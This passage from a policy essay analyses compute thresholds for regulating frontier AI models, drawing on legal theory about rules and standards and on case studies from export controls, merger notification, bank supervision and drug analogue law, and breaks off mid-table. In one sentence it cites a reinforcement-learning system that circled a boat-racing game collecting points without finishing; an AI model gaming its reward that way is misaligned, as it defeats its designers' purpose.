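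A real domain test might be worse than the one in the example. Suppose it still flagged 30 small models but only two of them were dangerous. Adding it to the 10^26 line would still reduce the loss, from 1,030 to 858 with light duties and from 1,150 to 1,090 with heavy ones. With light duties, however, it would no longer beat simply lowering the line, which has a loss of 786.

The best predictor of danger may also be hard to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* contrasts training compute, which can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, with statistics on how people use a released model, which may reflect risk well but are difficult to obtain. It calls for researchers to develop principles for weighing predictive power against difficulty of measurement.

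### Why every rule makes mistakes

A better second test reduces a rule's errors but doesn't eliminate them. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), and in summary in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), that such errors are inherent in rules. A rule applies to a class of cases, so it has to generalise, and generalisations about people or machines rarely hold in every case. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit badly in future circumstances that its drafters could not have imagined.

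DeCew, who reviewed the book, notes that Schauer doesn't consider such rules defective. For Schauer, a generalisation works as a rule only if it is "entrenched", meaning that officials follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. An official who ignores the 10^26 figure whenever a larger model looks safe is using it as a rule of thumb. Lawmakers can't write a trigger that binds officials and also never errs, because officials could correct every error only by checking each case against the law's purpose.

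A rule that covers too much may be easier to correct than one that covers too little. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest exception, while extending the rule to bears and pigs seems to claim more authority. He warns that this intuition depends on a view about which official mistakes are worse. Still, it suggests that a regulator without express power to adjust a rule will find it easier to excuse a harmless model above a compute threshold than to impose duties on a dangerous one below it. Lawmakers who don't intend to let the regulator add models therefore have a reason to draw the rule somewhat wider.

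In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) looked for ways to avoid the problems of rules without deciding everything case by case. He suggested, among other things, preferring rules that allocate entitlements and leave the outcome to private choice. With tradable pollution permits, for example, the law limits total pollution and companies bargain over who emits it. This approach seems unlikely to help with a trigger, because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when its developer buys an exemption from someone else.

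Sunstein's suggestion that officials and citizens have a legitimate way to soften a rigid rule fits better. For a trigger, this might mean letting a developer show that a model above the threshold is harmless. He would also judge rules and case-by-case decisions in their particular context, without a general preference for either.

### Comparing rules with standards as officials apply them

Rules make errors, but a standard might not make fewer. A standard such as "poses a serious risk" covers exactly the right models only if somebody judges every model correctly. Schauer's comparison is much like the expected-loss formula. He would weigh the frequency and harm of a rule's wrong results against the frequency and harm of the mistakes real officials make when they are free to depart from it. He doesn't think rules always do better, and he suspects that people tend to overestimate official error.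 But he finds it implausible that officials freed from rules would always make fewer mistakes.

Sunstein (2006), in *Problems with Minimalism*, similarly argues that a judicial preference for narrow rulings, fitted to the facts of each case, is no more defensible as a general policy than a preference for rules. Narrow rulings leave others with a heavy burden of decision and may well produce more errors.

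Officials' mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Sherwin, a legal scholar summarising a later argument of Schauer's, describes two biases that can affect a judge deciding a concrete dispute. Under the "availability" heuristic, people focus on facts that come easily to mind and neglect less vivid background probabilities. Under "anchoring", they stay too close to their starting reference point. An AI regulator who had just dealt with a widely reported cyberattack might overrate the danger of the next coding model and pay too little attention to a biological one.

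The tests that would inform such a regulator aren't settled either. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that organisations differ substantially on what counts as a dangerous capability, and that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often unwritten. Two careful officials could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model.

To add a standard to the invented example, suppose a regulator examines all 1,000 models, recognises 80% of the dangerous ones and correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones. It misses four dangerous models and raises 98 false alarms, for a loss of 498 with light duties and 890 with heavy ones. These losses are lower than those from either compute line alone but higher than those from the best design in the table (311 and 775), and they leave out the cost of examining the models. If the regulator recognised only half of the dangerous models, the losses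 would be 1,098 and 1,490, and even the simple line at 10^26 would do better.

Most of the models this regulator covers are harmless, even though it clears nine out of ten harmless models. It covers 16 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so about six of every seven covered models are false alarms. This happens because dangerous models are so rare. A regulator deciding case by case therefore has to be very accurate about harmless models to avoid burdening many of them.

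A fair comparison must also consider how officials apply the rule in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the compute regimes it reviewed rely on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. If the developers of two of the ten dangerous models above 10^26 reported false figures, the simple line would miss 12 dangerous models instead of ten. Its loss with light duties would then be 1,230, much higher than the loss under the regulator who recognises 80%. The standard would also do worse if developers could hide whole models from the regulator, but a false compute figure alone wouldn't defeat it.

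Kaplow points out that accuracy in individual decisions is worth more when a decision controls future activity, as with a licence, than when it only penalises something already done. A regulator's decision before release controls future activity, so a trigger may justify more expensive case-by-case review than an ordinary lawsuit would.

### Does catastrophic harm always justify a wider trigger?

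Putting a very high figure on the harm from a missed model can't help lawmakers decide where to stop extending coverage, because a high enough figure supports any extension that would catch even one dangerous model. If a missed model could contribute to thousands of deaths, a few hundred needless compliance bills may look trivial. In the example, raising the figure from 100 to 10,000 makes the widest design in the table the best one there, whether the duties are light or heavy, but covering all 1,000 models is better still.

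It also doesn't remove the need for an estimate. An extension that catches no dangerous models prevents no harm, whatever a catastrophe would cost. According to the Center for Data Innovation, frontier AI statutes define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. If the duties cost each harmless developer $5 million, covering the middle band would cost $780 million in false alarms. If the feared disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the extension would have to prevent 0.78 disasters on average to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect from covering four dangerous models. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, cutting its probability by 0.78 percentage points would be enough. A very small reduction in probability can be worthwhile when the harm is that large, but somebody still has to argue that the extension would achieve it.

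The regulator's attention is also limited. Suppose it can examine 50 models thoroughly in a year. With the line at 10^26, it can examine all 40 covered models, including the ten dangerous ones. With the line at 10^25, 200 models are covered, and examining 50 at random would reach only 3.5 dangerous ones on average. A sensible regulator would examine the 40 largest first, but it could then examine only ten of the other 160, and would find an average of 0.25 additional dangerous models.

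When the regulator is overstretched, duties that depend on officials examining the model are worth much less. This problem doesn't affect duties that work without official review. For example, a developer can secure its model's weights whether or not anyone at the agency reads its report.

Testing capacity is already scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, while aviation certification takes months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that overly broad criteria for incident reports can make useful information hard to find. It also cites an estimate that one US agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports, though the California report says the benefits probably far exceed that cost.

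A regulator can become overloaded even if nobody lowers the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI, as cited by the Center for Data Innovation, projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An agency staffed to examine 30 models could not examine most of those projected for 2030. Falling training costs could also lower the share of models above the threshold that are dangerous, although more capable models could raise it.

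Officials could produce the missing estimate by testing a random sample of models just below the line, but this is difficult when dangerous models are rare. In the example, a regulator that used its whole year's capacity to test 50 of the 160 middle-band models would have about a 22% chance of finding none of the four dangerous ones, even if its tests were perfect. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the models below the line are safe.

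## What thresholds and discretion have done in other fields

Regulators in other fields have used numerical thresholds and case-by-case powers for decades, so there is some evidence about the errors both approaches produce. US controls on computer exports relied on a threshold much like today's compute thresholds, and officials had to keep raising it. The United States sharply raised a size threshold for mergers in 2001 and another for banks in 2018, and researchers and officials have studied what followed. Drug law combines a list of named substances with a vague test for unlisted ones.

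### Computer export controls

In the 1990s, the United States required companies to get a licence before exporting powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. The trigger was the computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The main threshold rose repeatedly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper *The Governance Misspecification Problem* and *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

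| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| By January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This is nearly a thousandfold increase, most of it in the last two years. GAO measures the increase over eight years, which averages to a doubling about every ten months.

Officials based each new threshold mainly on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they set it at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. A 1998 law required the President to justify every increase to Congress in a report covering foreign availability, all significant military uses and the effect on national security. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August report mentioned only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on computers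 up to the new threshold. The increase most directly affected the 47 of those 172 applications that ran on machines between the old threshold and the new one.

The 2002 increase had the same weakness. Defense officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military applications. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs, so the threshold no longer separated militarily useful machines from the rest.

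Even the market forecast in the President's report was wrong. It named ten companies that would be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS in early 2002, but by May GAO had found only one, Unisys, making them. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, because industry had made its case informally.

Meanwhile, MTOPS was no longer a good measure of the computing power a country could obtain. Engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters, and by 2000 clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the licensing threshold for a single machine was 28,000. The measure was also poor for single machines, because it depended heavily on clock speed and left out factors such as how fast the computer retrieved data from memory. GAO reported that experts meeting in 1997 had found real performance could differ from the MTOPS figure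 by a factor of two.

Government agencies disagreed about whether clusters made the controls useless. The State Department thought they did, but a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster wasn't comparable to a single high-performance machine. In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because of clusters, but in 2002 it criticised the administration for ignoring the trouble that some countries had in building and running clusters. The threshold may therefore have continued to slow weapons programmes and raise their costs after it stopped blocking access to computing power. None of these reports measured that effect.

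The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS in April 2006, more than five years after GAO had called it outdated. The new measure, set out in the Federal Register (2006), was weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor), with a threshold of 0.75. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 no longer needed a licence. GAO couldn't determine why the agencies had chosen 0.75, because they had not recorded how they reached it.

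For AI, the case is good evidence that a figure tied to computing can go out of date within a year or two. It also suggests that a legal duty to justify each change doesn't ensure that officials analyse the danger. The problem of clusters applies less to AI training, because MTOPS measured the speed of one machine, whereas training compute is a total that doesn't fall when a training run is split among many small machines.

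The reason for raising the threshold is also weaker for AI. An export control achieves little once the buyer can get the same product elsewhere, so wide availability was a reason to stop controlling a computer. But a dangerous model still needs the safeguards that safety duties require, even if a hundred other models are equally capable.

More recent controls on AI chips show how companies can design around a numerical threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the Commerce Department announced a rule covering the modified chips on 17 October 2023, and that the rule took effect in less than a week. That was very fast for a regulation, but it still came a year after the original restriction.

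### Merger notification

Since 1976, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies planning a large merger to notify the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. Before that, companies could merge quietly and then fight the government in court for years. One challenge to a gas company's purchase of its only potential rival lasted 17 years. Notification lets the agencies object while a merger is still easy to stop. Smaller mergers are exempt from notification but remain subject to antitrust law, so the agencies can still challenge any they find out about.

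In 2001, Congress raised the merger notification threshold from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change to study how the threshold affected companies' behaviour. He compared mergers worth more than $50 million, which required notification throughout, with smaller ones that required it only before 2001. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers, with other mergers. Weaker scrutiny should mainly encourage competitors to merge, while an economic boom should affect both types of merger.

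Wollmann's sample included over 57,000 mergers across eighteen years. Among the newly exempt mergers, investigations fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with other types. Larger mergers showed no such difference between types. He concluded that effectively all of the rise came from companies responding to the reduced scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the change made over $50 billion of US output more concentrated in ten years.

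Deterrence probably explains most of this effect. The agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine afterwards, far too few to explain the effect directly. But competitors who expect the government to examine and block their merger may never propose it.

In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepted that the threshold had changed merger activity but denied that the study showed any harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, and these codes are often much broader than real markets. In 52 of 80 cartel prosecutions from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the market involved. Some of the additional mergers may have been harmless ones that companies had previously avoided because of notification costs. Wollmann wrote that his findings did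 not on their own favour one policy over another, since a higher threshold saves companies money and lets the agencies work on other cases.

Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers this objection. It examined kidney dialysis, where patients need a clinic nearby and even a small merger can leave a town with one provider. Wollmann found that exempt mergers almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration and reduced the quality of care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths. This is much stronger evidence of harm, but it comes from an industry where small mergers are unusually likely to matter.

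Figures for 2020 also suggest that the danger doesn't drop suddenly at the threshold. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the agencies investigated 169 of 1,637 reported mergers, or about 10%, and 8.4% of those less than $50 million above the threshold. An investigation doesn't prove that a merger is harmful, but since the agencies investigated mergers just above the threshold nearly as often as the rest, some just below it were probably worth investigating too.

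Companies may also have become more secretive. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that mergers with undisclosed values rose by nearly 50% after 2001 relative to those with published values. Publishing the terms of an exempt merger can alert the authorities to it, whereas they already know about a reportable one. This evidence is weaker than that of the 2019 study, because other changes in the merger market could also have affected how often companies published a price. Still, AI developers below a threshold might similarly publish less about their models.

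The most important result for AI is that exempting mergers from notification came close, in practice, to exempting them from antitrust law. This gives legislatures a reason to doubt that ordinary liability law will deal with dangerous models below a high compute threshold, at least where officials have no other good way of finding those models. The merger evidence doesn't show how strongly AI developers would respond to such an exemption, because their incentives differ. Competitors merge partly to gain power over prices, while most developers gain nothing from making a model dangerous, though they may gain from avoiding the cost of safeguards.

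### The European Commission and Illumina/Grail

The EU's fixed merger thresholds depend on turnover, so they can miss important mergers, such as the purchase of a start-up that has valuable technology but no sales. The European Commission tried to fill this gap by using discretion. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to review a merger that affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition. In March 2021, the Commission began encouraging countries to refer mergers that were below even their own national thresholds.

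The test case was Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina makes gene-sequencing machines, and Grail was developing blood tests for cancer. The announced price was $8 billion, but Grail had no sales in Europe, so the merger did not reach any EU or national threshold. France asked the Commission to review it, several other countries joined the request, and the Commission agreed in April 2021. Illumina completed the purchase that August without waiting for the result. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for completing it early.

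On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission never had the power to review Illumina's merger with Grail. It held that a country with its own merger thresholds can't use Article 22 to refer a merger that falls below them. The Court stressed that companies must be able to determine easily whether they have to notify a merger, and to whom. If the thresholds let important mergers escape review, it said, it was up to the legislature to change them. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine. By then Illumina, which had also faced a challenge from the US Federal Trade Commission, had separated from Grail.

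The court rejected a power that the legislature had not clearly granted, but left room for discretion that has an explicit legal basis. Italy, for example, has given its competition authority the power to call in some mergers below its thresholds. The authority used that power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages AI chips, to the European Commission, which accepted the referral and later approved the purchase. The need for an explicit power supports the suggestion, drawn from Schauer's work, that officials will find it harder to extend a rule than to make exceptions to it. A regulator that wants to cover AI models below a compute threshold would be much less open to legal challenge if the statute expressly let it do so.

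However, a single merger is very limited evidence about the value of discretion. It doesn't show how many harmful mergers the Commission's approach would have caught, or how many harmless ones it would have delayed or discouraged.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In US bank regulation, the legislature has granted discretion explicitly. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter regulation of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter regulation to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it thought this appropriate for financial stability or the safety of the bank. Congress therefore applied a rule to the largest banks and a standard to those in the middle.

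In 2019, the Federal Reserve used its discretion to write another set of rules, which sorted banks into four categories by size and other indicators. Most banks in the middle range went into the category with the lightest requirements. A bank usually moved to a stricter category only after its average assets over four quarters had crossed a threshold, and some duties began even later.

Silicon Valley Bank grew too quickly for this system. Its parent company's assets rose from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank was unusually vulnerable to a run because about 94% of its deposits were uninsured and many of its customers were technology companies with close ties to one another. It had also invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw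 another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. Although the bank was well below the $250 billion threshold, they then guaranteed all of its deposits because they feared that its failure would spread to other banks.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own oversight of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review first blamed the bank's managers and directors. It then found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, or done enough to make it fix the ones they identified. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Staff told the reviewers that policy had shifted towards reducing the burden on banks, and that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

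The changes to the thresholds also mattered, according to the review. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a period of heavy withdrawals. It would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Under the new rules, its first official stress test was not due until 2024, three years after it crossed the $100 billion threshold.

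This evidence is weaker than Wollmann's. The review relied on documents and interviews at one bank, and had no comparison group of similar banks under the old threshold. Meeting the earlier requirement might not have saved the bank, because the requirement assumed far slower withdrawals than customers attempted. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing its own failure, and the official who led the review favoured stronger regulation. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that a single board member had overseen the review and called for an independent one.

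Still, the review describes in some detail how the Federal Reserve left its discretion unused. It knew about the bank, had the legal power to impose stricter standards on it, and had already found serious problems. This matters for AI because proposals to give a regulator power over models below a threshold often assume that it will use that power when it sees danger. The 2018 law left banks in the middle range out of the stricter standards unless officials made a case for including them, and the shift in policy seems to have made this harder. A law that included these banks unless officials made a case for excluding them would have been less vulnerable to this problem, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

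We can't infer from the banking case whether an AI regulator would fail to find dangerous models, because bank supervisors start with much better information. Every US bank needs a charter and files regular financial reports, while a regulator may not know about an AI developer below the threshold.

### Controlled drugs and their analogues

Under the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the government lists drugs in five schedules, and selling a listed drug without authorisation is a crime. The list makes clear which drugs are controlled, but by the early 1980s underground chemists were slightly altering the molecules of listed drugs to make new, legal ones with similar effects. Officials could add each new drug to the list, and from 1984 they could do so quickly in an emergency, but chemists could then make another variant.

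In 1986 Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act, which covers substances that are not on the list. Prosecutors must show that the drug's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to a substance in one of the two strictest schedules. Most courts also require them to show that its effect is substantially similar or greater, or that the seller claimed or intended it to be. If the drug is also meant for human consumption, the law treats it like a drug in the strictest schedule.

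Chemists have no agreed measure of when two structures are substantially similar, so the outcome of a trial often depends on conflicting expert testimony. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado held that the Federal Analogue Act was too vague to apply to one drug, partly because the government's own chemists had disagreed about it. Appeals courts have mostly upheld the law, but people may still not know in advance whether a substance is illegal. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), shopkeepers had asked the police to test the incense they sold and offered to stop selling it until the results came back. Prosecutors charged them anyway, and an appeals court overturned their convictions because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury about what the defendants had to know to be guilty.

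In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a seller must know to be convicted of distributing an analogue of a controlled drug. Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants known as "bath salts" through a shop in Virginia, in packets that said the contents were not for human consumption. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict him if he meant people to consume the stimulants. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know that this made it illegal. The Court thought this requirement reduced any problem of vagueness, since it protects people who don't know what they are selling. But the Court did not explain how similar two chemical structures must be for one substance to count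 as an analogue of the other.

Officials have since used a rule for fentanyl-related substances. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned them as a class, defined by specified changes to the fentanyl molecule, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. The definition covers drugs that nobody has made yet, and a chemist can work out in advance whether it includes a particular molecule. It also covers some molecules that may be harmless or medically useful, because chemical structure doesn't perfectly predict effect.

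These cases show how a standard can reach things a list misses, and why courts worry about using one to punish people. They don't show whether the Analogue Act reduced drug use or how many sellers it deterred. The fair-notice objection is strongest where a mistake can lead to years in prison. It would be weaker for a duty to notify a regulator about an AI model, especially if the regulator first decided the model was covered and imposed duties only from that date. A test for unlisted AI models would still need some account of which similarities matter.

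McFadden's solution would also work badly for AI. Requiring proof of knowledge protects an honest shopkeeper, but an AI developer can often avoid learning what its model can do by not testing it. If duties applied only to developers who knew their models were dangerous, careless developers might escape duties that careful ones would have to meet.

### Why proxies stop serving their purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* offers a general explanation of why legal rules fail in these ways, based on research on AI safety. Engineers often train a system on a proxy, something easy to measure, instead of what they really want. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The paper argues that lawmakers make a similar mistake, which it calls "governance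 misspecification," when they write a rule around a proxy that doesn't work, so that the law as officials interpret and enforce it fails to achieve its purpose.

A rule that relies on a proxy can cover too much or too little for several reasons. Lawmakers may be too confident about how a technology will develop, as Congress was in 1992 when it regulated digital audio tape recorders and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Within seven years, a court held that an early MP3 player fell outside the law. Lawmakers may also misunderstand the technology. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. A proxy may also work at first and then fail as the technology changes.

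The paper puts MTOPS in this last group, and the history of clusters fits that classification well. But GAO's evidence adds a second cause, which is that officials had stopped basing the threshold on the danger.

Merger notification fits less neatly. A merger's price was always a loose measure of its harm, especially in local markets. Since 2005 the threshold has risen with the size of the economy, and it now stands at about $134 million, according to Wollmann. This keeps the figure current in one sense, but doesn't make price a better measure of harm. Congress may also have accepted more harmful mergers in return for much less paperwork. The paper follows Schauer in holding that rules always make some errors, but it does not specify how many make a rule misspecified. Settling that would require an estimate of expected loss, and Wollmann's work supplies only part of one.

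Asset size was a poor proxy for the risk of a damaging run at Silicon Valley Bank, but better drafting would have solved only part of the problem. Supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank without relying on the asset threshold, and did not act on them forcefully enough. The paper's definition can include this failure because it covers how officials enforce a law, though most of the paper's remedies concern how lawmakers write and revise rules.

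One of those remedies is to avoid proxies where possible. The paper's example is US antitrust law, which directly prohibits agreements that restrain trade. But the merger evidence shows that antitrust law can depend heavily on a proxy in practice, because agencies rarely investigated mergers that companies didn't have to report. The Analogue Act also relies less on a list of names only because it uses another proxy, similarity of chemical structure. If a law directly prohibited releasing dangerous AI models, the regulator would still need some way to decide which models to look at.

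The paper also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and telling courts to interpret the rule accordingly. This may help, but Illumina/Grail shows that a law can have competing purposes. The Commission wanted to catch harmful mergers, while the Court gave great weight to letting companies know in advance whether they had to notify. A purpose clause in an AI law would need to specify which purpose should prevail when a model below the threshold looks dangerous.

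The paper also suggests regular review, which had a poor record for MTOPS. The law required a justification for every change, and GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The paper acknowledges that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A review of an AI threshold would therefore be more useful if officials had to test some models near the threshold and could rely less on what companies told them.

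Cheaper computing and better algorithms, the two trends that the drafters of SB 1047 tried to allow for, both affect compute thresholds for AI. The paper reports that together they cut the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Even raising the threshold promptly would offset only the cheaper computing, and would exempt more of the capable models that better algorithms make possible.

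## Setting a fixed figure for compute, cost or company size

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute from two numbers that it chooses before training starts. One is the number of parameters, which is another name for the model's weights. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

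For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under two-thirds of the EU's figure of 10^25, and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 in American laws.

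An official can check a compute figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it actually reached. For example, a company might run 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. Each has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If they reached 40% of their top speed, the run would take about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 1.6 × 10^25 at 30% and 2.6 × 10^25 at 50%, so a dispute about this share matters only to a developer that is already close to the threshold.

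### Deciding what to count

The arithmetic is easy, but lawmakers have to decide which computing to count. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model (2024) had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the 37 billion are counted, and 6 × 10^25 if all 671 billion are, which is 18 times higher and above the EU's threshold. The lower figure is correct because parameters that aren't used for a token do no arithmetic.

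Synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote, makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, since the model's weights stay the same. If a 400-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the first example, generating them took another 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Including this brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold.

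The recitals of the EU's AI Act (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) count the computing used for synthetic data, the main training run and fine-tuning. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The simple formula leaves out the computing used for these attempts, so it increasingly underestimates the total for models trained this way.

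Lawmakers also have to decide how to treat a company that builds on someone else's model. A start-up might download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, then fine-tune it with 10^23 more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the result could count as a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. It is less clear that the start-up would be a "frontier developer", since it supplied only 0.05% of the compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if its changes took more than a third as much compute as the original training.

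### The figures in law and in proposals

American bills mostly use a high compute figure, often alongside a cost or revenue figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces this approach to Executive Order 14110. California's SB 53 (2025), which requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, has become the model for other states. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of its framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared them with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft.

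Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released that draft in June 2026. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as legislative text for one part of the draft. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced S. 2938 in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own proposal in June 2026, with a compute threshold of 10^25. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the proposal's scope.

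| Law or proposal | Status | Compute (FLOP) | Cost or size condition | Is crossing the compute figure enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Above 10^26, with a lower figure for biological data | None | Yes, for reporting duties |
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 | None | Yes, unless the provider shows that its model poses no systemic risk |
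| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 | Over $500m revenue in the previous year | Only for the lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Over $500m revenue in the previous year | Not for the duty to have a safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | Above 10^26 | Separate class of large developers | Not for large developers' duties |
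| S. 2938 | Introduced 2025 | Above 10^26 | None | Yes |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 | A revenue test for frontier developers | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending; a higher tier at $5bn and $10bn | Not for the framework and audit duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Published June 2026 | Above 10^25 | Over $500m AI revenue a year, or over $1bn AI research spending | No |

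S. 2938 is unusual in attaching a severe duty to compute alone. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and violations would carry a penalty of $1 million a day. The duty would apply equally to a university and to Google. Each harmless model above the threshold would be a false alarm that places a heavy burden on its developer. Epoch AI's projections imply that the number of notable models above 10^26 operations will nearly double each year between 2027 and 2030, from about 30 to more than 200.

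The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has tiers. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The duties with the highest fixed costs therefore fall on the companies best able to pay for them.

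### Why lawmakers choose compute

A developer plans a large training run months ahead, so it can tell from its own budget whether a compute trigger will cover the model. It can then secure its systems before training produces weights that could be stolen.

A compute figure is also easy to check once the regulator has the records, and the regulator can compare it with cloud invoices and electricity use. Two engineers with the same records should reach answers well within a factor of two of each other, while compute varies across AI models by many powers of ten, so few cases should be close enough to the threshold to dispute. The weakness is access to the records, because developers report their own figures, and a correct calculation still gives the wrong total if a developer leaves out half its chips.

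Compute costs money, so a high compute threshold exempts small developers without a separate exemption. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. At the same price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Few start-ups could spend $140 million on one run, but a well-funded one could certainly spend $14 million. If lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 and want to exempt small companies, they therefore need some other way to do it.

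### How the figure goes out of date

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. If the requirement falls by a factor of 6 each year, the same model would take about 4.6 × 10^23.

| Years later | Compute needed, falling 3x a year | Compute needed, falling 6x a year |
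| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
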